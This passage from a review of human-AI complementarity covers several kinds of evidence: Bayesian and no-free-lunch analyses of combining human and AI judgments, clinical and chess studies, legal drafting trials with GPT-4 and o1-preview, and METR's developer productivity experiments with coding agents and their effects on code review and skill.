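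Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 36.7% to 20.6% on the AI's errors, researchers would need about 120 judgements of those errors in each group. That means 240 cases per group if the AI is wrong half the time, but 2,400 if it is wrong 5% of the time. They would need still more because judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another. The number of cases required is a good reason to plant errors in a small trial, but it doesn't make the results apply to ordinary work.

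Researchers could reduce the cost by collecting real AI errors in advance and mixing them with right answers. If they randomly assigned professionals to see errors in either half of the cases or one in twenty, they would also learn whether errors are harder to catch when they are rare.

The designs should include one that shows people the evidence but hides the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results without its answer. They want researchers to test this design on mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence, because a routing rule based on confidence would never send those cases to a person. If people catch these mistakes when they see the evidence, a better screen could help them correct errors that routing would miss. If they miss the mistakes under every design, having people review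 the AI's confident answers would take time and add little.

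## Does a person still add anything when the AI is better?

An AI can be more accurate than a person on average and still be wrong on cases that the person gets right. In the 100-case example, the AI gets 75 cases right and the person gets 70, but the person is right on 15 of the 25 cases the AI gets wrong. The person can therefore still add something if someone can tell which cases those are.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can beat their unaided score by always following a more accurate AI. Legal and ethical reasons aside, involving people is worthwhile only if they and the AI together score higher than the AI alone.

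### How a weaker partner can help

A second judge is most useful when it draws on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Because healthy people are so common, a flag from either the doctor or the AI alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%, which may justify a treatment that neither flag could justify alone. But if both read the same scan and always flag the same patients, the second flag leaves the chance at 6.5%.

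In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how much such differences help. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or oven, and rate their confidence. Five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 pictures. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. The judgments of a person and a network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two networks. As a result, adding a less accurate person's answers to a network's could improve accuracy more than adding those of a second network that outperformed the person.

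The person can't be too far behind, however. Let *h* and *m* measure how well the person and the network separate the right label from the wrong ones, and let ρ be the correlation between their judgments. If the two are equally noisy, their combined ability is

√[(*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) / (1 − ρ²)].

When judgments are correlated about as strongly as in the experiment, a person is a better partner for a network than a second, equally good network only if the person has at least 72% of the network's ability. If the person's judgments were unrelated to the network's, 41% would be enough. Steyvers and colleagues therefore describe the range in which people and machines complement each other as fairly narrow. Their test is harder than the usual one, because the mixed pair had to beat a pair of people and a pair of networks, not just its own better member.

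The formula that combined the answers in this experiment was fitted to how people and AI had judged pictures with known labels. A doctor who disagrees with an AI usually has no comparable record of how they and the AI have judged past cases.

### Why confidence alone can't guarantee a gain

When there is no record to go on, following whichever party is more confident can do worse than the less accurate party would alone, even if both parties' confidence is perfectly calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is true of every fixed rule that turns the two parties' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

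This invented set of 100 cases shows how that can happen.

| Cases | AI's probability of "yes" | Person's probability of "yes" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the AI gives "yes" a probability of 80% in 75 cases, and the answer is "yes" in 60 of them. Each alone gets 75 cases right. Following whichever is more confident means answering "yes" in all 30 disagreements, which is wrong every time, so only 60 cases are right. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result. But someone with records of similar cases would know that the answer is "no" whenever the two disagree, and would get 90 right.

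The theorem covers rules that use each party's confidence on each case, so it is stronger than Campagner and colleagues suggest when they describe it as being about rules that use only overall accuracy. It shows that calibrated confidence can't guarantee that combining judgments will succeed, not that most combinations fail. According to Peng and colleagues, combining judgments is more reliable when the judgments are independent, or when someone has learned from past cases which party tends to be right when they disagree.

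The theorem also allows one party to decide every case except those in which the other is rightly certain that the first has made an obvious mistake. The friend who knows about the professor's broken leg has that certainty. Being 95% sure is not enough, because someone whose confidence is accurate on average may still be badly overconfident in the cases where the AI disagrees.

### When the AI is too weak or too strong to help

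*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models what happens as the AI improves while the person keeps making the same mistake of treating its advice as entirely separate evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found this double counting among radiologists. How much harm it does depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

Suppose a guess with no evidence has an average squared error of 1, the person's evidence halves this to 0.50, and the AI has 10% more evidence than the person, which gives it an error of 0.48. If 20% of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, a person who counts the shared evidence twice still reduces the error to 0.37 by using the AI. If 85% overlaps, the same mistake raises the error to 0.52, which is worse than the person or the AI alone.

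Under the same assumptions, the model's formulas give the best arrangement at each level of AI ability. In the table, AI ability is the amount of evidence the AI has, as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | Up to 3.1 | Above 3.1 |
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.5 | Above 1.5 |
| 67% | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
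| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, a weak AI makes the person's judgments worse, because it mostly repeats evidence the person already has and the person counts it twice. A stronger AI adds enough new evidence to outweigh that mistake. An even stronger AI does better alone, because the evidence only the person has helps less than the double counting hurts. As overlap increases, the range of AI ability in which the pair does best narrows from both ends until it disappears.

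The upper threshold exists only because the person doesn't allow correctly for the evidence they share with the AI. In the case with 85% overlap, someone who did so would have an error of 0.472, slightly lower than the AI's 0.476. In this model, a person with any evidence of their own always has something to add, but beyond the threshold, someone who makes this mistake decides less accurately than the AI would alone. Training people to recognise shared evidence, or designing a screen that separates it from new evidence, would raise the threshold.

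Better models don't necessarily increase the overlap. If each new model draws more evidence from the same pool, such as medical records, the share of its evidence that the doctor already knows stays about the same. The overlap changes when developers give the AI new kinds of data or when doctors change what they look at. These thresholds are still theoretical, since the paper leaves measuring overlap in real work to future research.

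### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues look only at who was right, without assuming anything about how people reason. As in the 100-case example, people working with a more accurate AI improve on it only if they are right in most of the cases where they overrule it. If the person is more accurate, the AI helps only if the person is right in most of the cases where they give way to it. If people sometimes abandon an answer they shared with the AI, the gains from disagreements must also outweigh any net loss from those changes.

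They applied these conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together | Kept their right answer when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's right answer when they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
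| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

Clinicians and AI complemented each other in the last three studies, where the AI was no better than the clinicians, but not in the first four, where the AI was better by 3 to 11 points. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes.

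Their own counts suggest a different explanation. In the four failures, clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer at least 84% of the time. Clinicians in two of the three successes did so less often. The clinicians in the failures did not accept enough good advice. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they changed their answer at most 41% of the time. In the study of gut bleeding, clinicians would have had to accept about 65% of this advice, instead of 37%, to outperform the AI, assuming nothing else changed.

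The four failures therefore look more like underreliance than like people giving up on correcting a strong AI. Clinicians had committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. A dominance trap could still arise where people see the AI's answer first or have used a reliable system for months, but these studies don't test either condition. Five of the seven used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a real AI's.

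### Chess, where both sides see the whole board

Chess players have worked for decades with programs, called engines, that play better than they do. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 in which teams of a person and an engine beat the best people and the best engines playing alone. Players in these teams, called centaurs, said they had worked out where they were better than the engine, even though it was stronger overall.

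Shoresh also built artificial teams from Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, and Maia, a program that imitates human moves. The simulations showed a high potential for the two to play better together, but they don't show that a real player could tell which partner to follow in each position.

By the 2020s, people seemed to have much less to add. Edwards, who wrote *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, a slow form of the game in which players may use engines. In one of his earlier games, a leading book and the engines of the time recommended castling because it kept an extra pawn, but castling led to an endgame White could not win. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

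Then engines based on neural networks became widely available. Edwards won the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with a margin of twelve. Edwards reports that strong tournaments now regularly end without anyone winning a game. In the final, he still had one plan that he thought the engines could not find, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50 such moves.

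The draws are not conclusive, because two nearly perfect players may draw every game even if each contributes something. A tournament in which everyone has an engine also can't show how the engine would do alone. A better test would match an engine against the same engine with a human partner, using equal hardware and time. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, which classified 84 groups of recent chess studies, lists human-AI complementarity as a subject that still needs research.

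Chess is also an unusually hard test for the person, because the board contains all the relevant information. The player knows nothing like the broken leg that the engine doesn't, and can help only by analysing the position better than the engine in some respect. Any such advantage shrinks as engines improve.

### People, a language model and an ordering program

Shops have to order stock before they know what customers will buy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how people, a language model and a standard ordering program place these orders together. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of up to three products in games that used real sales data from the clothing company H&M. The program calculated orders from past demand. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, received the program's recommendation and could recommend a different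 order.

The scores show profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the program's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Model that saw the program's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Model with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

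People who made the final decision with the model's help did better than people without the model and better than the model alone. Participants who gave the model guidance only every four rounds did significantly worse than those who made each decision.

Average performance could improve even if no one did better than both the AI and their unaided self, for example if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many participants outperformed both. Suppose that 80% of people would score at most 0.5 using the better of their own decisions and the AI's, but only 40% score that low when they work with the AI. At least 40% must then have outperformed both. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of participants did so, depending on the game. These estimates are uncertain because each group had only about 20 people per game, and chance alone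 can produce a gap between such small groups.

The average results for individuals were also mixed. The gain over the better of the person and the AI was clear in only one of the three games. In the game where the AI did best relative to the participants, the estimated gain was slightly negative, though consistent with no effect.

Baek and colleagues found that participants helped by reacting to sudden changes in demand, remembering that blazers sell poorly in summer, and noticing when an order had been lost in transit. The model could do all of these things but sometimes failed to. Participants had the same information as the model, so their contribution was to catch lapses in its reasoning that a stronger model might not make.

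The useful partner can also be a program. On a larger set of 1,320 inventory problems, with no people involved, the program scored 0.445 and the model 0.494, but the model scored 0.538 when given the program's recommendation. The program helped despite its lower score because it calculated orders more precisely, while the model was better at detecting change. A company considering a human reviewer should ask whether a second program would catch the same mistakes at lower cost.

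### What carries over to the models of late 2026

The mathematical conditions hold for any model, but the gains researchers measured with older models may not hold for newer ones. Suppose a new AI gets 95 of the 100 cases right, while the person still gets 70, including 3 of the AI's 5 errors. They now disagree on 31 cases, and the person is right in 3 of them, or about 10%. With the old AI, the person was right in 15 of 35 disagreements, or 43%. Even if the person corrects all 3 errors, they can reject no more than 2 of the 28 right answers they disagree with and still do better than the AI alone. The person knows as much as before, but the few cases where that knowledge helps are much harder to find.

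Lists of things that people do better than AI go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, as evidence of a lasting human advantage. People succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts, while leading models scored under 5% when the test appeared in 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The share of items that only people got right in the study by Shi and colleagues, 12.7%, may also shrink as models improve.

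Some human contributions remain useful however well the AI reasons, because they supply information it can't access. A more capable model still can't take account of a broken leg that isn't in its input. It can't tell from a typed summary that a patient's abdomen is rigid unless someone has examined the patient and written that down. In the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, participants beat the AI when they had a photograph that it lacked, and making the AI better at using floor area would not have given it the information in the photograph.

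But these advantages last only while the AI lacks the information. A developer could give the pricing model the photograph, and a hospital could add cameras or sensors. Often the person can tell the AI what they know. A nurse who reports the rigid abdomen before the AI makes its diagnosis contributes essential information without having to overrule the AI. The person's advantage will last longer where information is hard to put into words or where people don't realise it matters until they see the AI's mistake.

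Better predictions can't settle questions of value. Suppose that one cancer treatment offers an average of six more months of life than another but causes severe nausea. Even a perfect forecast of both outcomes doesn't determine which is better for a particular patient. An AI might learn to predict what similar patients choose, but this patient still has the right to choose differently. Margondai and colleagues distinguish this kind of judgment, knowing what to aim for, from the ability to check whether an output is right. A stronger model can replace much of the checking, but that doesn't give it the authority to set the aim.

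### Measuring what the person adds

An organisation can test whether its staff know anything useful that the AI doesn't. It would record each person's judgment before they see the AI's answer, then record that answer and the outcome. Analysts could use half of these cases to build the best rule they can for combining the two judgments, then try it on the other half. If the rule does no better than the AI alone, the staff's judgments would probably do little to improve the AI's answers on that task. The analysts should also replace the person with a second AI model to see whether it provides the same benefit.

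The test needs many cases when the AI is good. Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers correct 20 of those errors but reject 10 right answers. They have improved accuracy by one percentage point, but if their changes were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten. The organisation would also have to repeat the test after each major change to the AI.

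A useful rule would not show whether the person should make the final decision, but a hospital could test this by randomly assigning cases to three arrangements: the AI alone, the AI with a clinician's observations entered before it answers, and a clinician who sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. If the AI with the observations outperforms the AI alone and does as well as the clinician who makes the final decision, the hospital needs clinicians to examine patients but gains no accuracy from letting them overrule the AI.

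## Are writing, drafting and coding different from choosing an answer?

There are two reasons to expect people and AI to work together better on creation tasks, such as writing and programming, than on decision tasks. The first is that someone editing a draft can keep most of it, rewrite one paragraph and then read it again, while someone checking a yes-or-no answer can only keep it or replace it. The second is that open-ended work has many parts, which need different skills. A lawyer drafting a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, has to fill in names and dates, which is routine, and choose which claims to bring, which takes judgment.

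Suppose an AI drafts eight of a memo's ten sections well, and a lawyer working alone would write seven well. Choosing between the two memos gives at most eight good sections, but editing the AI's memo could produce ten. As in the 100-case example, though, the lawyer improves on the AI's memo only if they repair more sections than they spoil.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gave some support to this view, but its average gain for creation tasks was not statistically significant. By contrast, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 significantly improved students' results on simple multiple-choice questions in law school exams, but not on complex essays. Exams leave little time for revision, though, so they are a poor test of whether revising helps.

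### Law students with GPT-4

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran a randomised trial of more realistic legal work. Sixty law students at the University of Minnesota, trained for several hours in using GPT-4, each completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's job, some with GPT-4 and some without. Graders marked the work without knowing whether GPT-4 had been used.

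| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

The students worked faster with GPT-4 on every task, but the changes in quality were small and inconsistent. On the tasks where GPT-4 was most useful, it improved the weakest students' work most, but it saved fast and slow students roughly the same amount of time. Before seeing their results, the students correctly said that GPT-4 had helped their speed more than their quality, and they correctly identified the tasks where it had improved quality most.

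### A reasoning model and a retrieval tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that compared two newer kinds of AI with working without AI. One was a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before it answers. The other was a retrieval tool, Vincent AI from the legal technology company vLex, which searches legal sources and bases its answer on what it finds. According to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025), 127 law students each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two with no AI.

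The next table uses figures from LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Hallucinations are things the AI made up, such as a court case that doesn't exist.

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on the tasks that improved | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in all the students' work | 11 | 3 |

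Quality improved on four of the six tasks, mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear gain came when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document that the researchers had supplied. Better writing is weak evidence of sounder analysis, since graders in the consulting experiment preferred recommendations written with GPT-4 even when those recommendations named the wrong brand.

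Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract that students drafted. In the earlier trial, GPT-4 helped most with a contract. The two results make it hard to say which kinds of drafting suit AI.

The difference in hallucinations is also uncertain. If every student finished, each tool was used for about 254 pieces of work, with 11 hallucinations for o1-preview (one in every 23 pieces) and 3 for Vincent (one in every 85). But if the tools were equally prone to hallucinate and each hallucination were independent, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in 17. The working-paper abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* also reports that students with Vincent produced roughly as many hallucinations as students with no AI.

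### Why lawyers still file invented citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. Invented cases should be among the easiest errors to catch, because a lawyer can look them up. Better models have not clearly solved the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which citation hallucinations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. It also cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

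Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could take several steps to check each excerpt, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55.0%. If both figures describe the same warnings, only about 41% of the warnings were right, and a lawyer would get about 122 false alarms for every 84 errors found. The warnings are still useful for deciding which citations to look up, but all the models struggled with subtler errors.

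A tool can also make checking easier by directing people to the original text. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The paper's own randomised trial tested a tool with highlights and citations for reviewing default judgments in debt cases, which a court can enter when a defendant doesn't respond. People with the tool were faster and more accurate. Reviewing a judgment is more like making a decision than creating something, so the ease of checking may matter more than whether the work is open-ended.

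### When AI revises a person's draft

A person can also write the first draft and then revise it with AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial of this approach by Nicholas Bednar and colleagues with about 100 law students. Two groups first combined several legal sources into a summary of a rule. Only one group used AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its work was 50% to 70% better than the other group's. Both groups later applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, then revised their memos with Gemini.

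The AI's revisions often improved weak memos but sometimes made strong ones worse. This makes sense if the AI fixes weak sections and spoils good ones at similar rates in every draft. A ten-section memo with four good sections has six to fix and four that could be spoiled, while one with nine good sections has one to fix and nine that could be spoiled.

The design leaves two other explanations open. Some strong memos probably earned high marks partly by luck, and those would tend to score lower on a second marking whatever the students did. The students also had only 20 minutes to revise, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, and no group revised without AI. Strong memos might also have got worse in a hurried revision without AI.

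### Programmers with Copilot

In programming, much of the early evidence came from studies of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues tested it in three field experiments with software developers at work. They counted pull requests, proposed changes that other programmers usually review before adding them to a project.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) groups these experiments with two other studies of ordinary programming work, which counted lines of code or saved changes. The three studies found increases of 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise even when developers get no more useful work done, because a developer with AI may write longer code for the same function or split one change into several pull requests.

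Timing a fixed task avoids that problem. In an earlier experiment, developers with Copilot built a simple web server 56% faster than those without it. But unlike most jobs in a large, old project, the task was self-contained, resembled code that probably appeared many times in the AI's training data, and came with automatic tests that showed developers whether their program worked.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

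Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed 16 experienced programmers on real work. The programmers maintained open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

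Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Unlike the law students, these developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so a company that relied on their impressions would have wrongly concluded that AI was saving time.

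Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the AI and review its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The quality of the pull requests seemed similar with and without AI.

### METR's second experiment

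METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can complete much of a task on their own. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The table shows the earlier estimate and the new ones, which METR (2026) published in February 2026.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed (95% interval) |
|---|---|
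| First trial, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR also calls the data unreliable, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

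An experiment underestimates the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the others. AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks on which AI helps, the experiment will measure only a 14% saving. METR therefore thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

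An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits that explanation. It estimated that AI cut task time by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold from the experiment.

### Familiar code, unstated requirements and automatic tests

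METR's first trial suggests that AI helps least when the developer knows the code well. Developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, and they said their experience made it hard for the AI to add anything. This is because, as with checking contracts, AI saves time only if prompting it and checking its output take less time than the work it saves, and it saves an expert less work.

Suppose that 40% of the AI's attempts are usable and that a developer does the task by hand when an attempt fails. Prompting and checking take 20 minutes when the developer has to read the code, and 8 minutes when automatic tests do most of the checking. The table gives the average minutes per task.

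| | Without AI | With AI, checking by reading | With AI and automatic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who knows the code | 30 | 38 | 26 |
| Newcomer | 120 | 92 | 80 |

The same AI slows the expert down by 27% and saves the newcomer 23%. With tests, both save time.

However, tests can check only what somebody has written into them. Large projects also have unwritten requirements, such as how to name things or which older feature a change must not disturb. Several developers in the first trial reported that the AI didn't use this knowledge. In preliminary work, METR had agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt tasks from some of the same projects without human help. The agents often got the main function right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

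Writing the requirements down may help. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects that had begun to use coding agents. Some projects had files of instructions for the AI, such as coding standards, and others did not. Among projects that had not used AI coding tools before, code complexity rose by 27% in those with such files and 53% in those without. The difference may arise because teams that write instructions are more careful in general, and the researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

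The evidence that familiarity with a project explains the slowdown is weaker than it first appears. METR warns that its first trial was too small to establish which features of the work were responsible. In the second experiment, the new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, where we would expect AI to help more. Their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers'. This difference could easily be due to chance or to which tasks people withheld, but it doesn't support the familiarity explanation.

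### The missing baseline

All of these trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't, and none tested AI alone. Any gains they found therefore show that AI helped people (augmentation), but can't show whether people improved the AI's work or made it worse.

The researchers left out the AI-alone group on purpose. Choi and colleagues argue that assistance is the more realistic use because lawyers have an ethical duty to ensure their work is accurate and serves the client. The registered plan for the later trial, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, also lists only a group without AI and a group for each tool. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz defends this comparison, saying what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform lawyers without it.

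That is the right test for a law firm that must have a lawyer sign the work, but it doesn't tell the firm whether the lawyer should spend two hours rewriting the draft or ten minutes checking the citations. To decide that, the firm needs to know how good the draft was before anyone edited it.

Some students in the trials may have moved towards the AI's level rather than adding to it. Suppose the AI's own work would score 80, and each student with AI ends up halfway between their usual score and 80. Students who usually score 50, 70 and 90 would then score 65, 75 and 85. The weakest student would gain the most, the strongest would lose, and the average would rise from 70 to 75, still below the AI's 80. The larger gains among weaker students in the first legal trial and the damage to strong memos in the revision trial both fit this pattern. Other explanations also fit. For example, weaker students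 may have made more errors for the AI to point out.

Some research has the opposite gap, in that it doesn't test people working with AI. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared consumer complaints drafted by language models alone with those drafted by human experts alone. Evaluators praised the experts' strategic framing and attention to detail, and the study concluded that people were still better at high-stakes drafting. But it can't show whether experts using AI would have done better than experts alone.

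A study can rule out complementarity without testing the AI alone. Complementarity requires a person working with AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, so doing worse than either one rules it out. In METR's first trial, developers with AI were slower than developers without it and produced work of similar quality. That rules out complementarity on speed for those tasks and tools.

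### When agents finish whole tasks

Coding agents can now plan a change, edit many files and submit a pull request with little help. The person's work shifts to describing the task and reviewing the result. This makes METR's original measure harder to use, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs and can't easily say how long each task took.

Counts of code overstate how much agents increase finished work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed programming work at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, assuming the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But firms did not finish significantly more tasks or projects, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

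Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Longer reviews can cancel the gain from faster writing. Suppose a team spends 60 hours a week writing code and 40 reviewing it, and each feature takes six hours to write and four to review, so the team finishes ten features a week. If agents cut writing to three hours per feature but raise review to five, the team can write 20 features a week but review only eight, so it finishes fewer than before. If it moved people from writing to reviewing, it could finish 12.

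Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang similarly found that much of the gain in writing code was lost before software was released. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The researchers expect AI to ease the human bottlenecks as it improves.

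Agents may also leave more work for later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted agents with similar projects that didn't. The number of saved changes rose by 36% where agents were the first visible AI tool, but by only 3%, which chance could explain, where developers already used AI in their code editors. In both groups, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%, and automatic checks gave about 18% more warnings of possible faults. Some of these differences had begun to appear before the projects adopted agents, so the agents may not have caused all of them.

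The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors.

Agents make the missing AI-alone baseline easier to collect, because an agent's first submission shows what the AI can do before anyone corrects it. A company could save that version, run the tests on it and have reviewers grade it without knowing whether a person had edited it. Comparing it with the final version would show what human review added. To test for complementarity, the company would also need a random sample of tasks done without AI.

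The share of agents' work that people accept doesn't measure how well agents perform alone, because it reflects some human help. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu cite a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But people had chosen those tasks and could ask for changes before accepting the code.

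## Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

Most experiments on AI assistance last an hour or two, and participants rely on skills they built without it. A design that works on the first day may fail later if using it weakens those skills. Suppose that after a year of reading the AI's answers, the person in the stronger team from the 100-case example corrects only 5 of the AI's errors instead of 10. The team's score would fall from 79 to 74, one point below the AI's score alone.

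People can lack the knowledge to check an AI for different reasons. An experienced doctor may lose a skill through disuse, which researchers call deskilling. To detect it, they have to test the same people over time. A trainee who has always had AI may never acquire the skill. Researchers can look for this by comparing people who learn with and without AI. A skilled programmer may not understand a particular program because an agent wrote it. To measure understanding, researchers have to ask people about the work they have just produced.

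### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

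Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given snippet was for.

Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their website using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better because it started from more complete websites, but it did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

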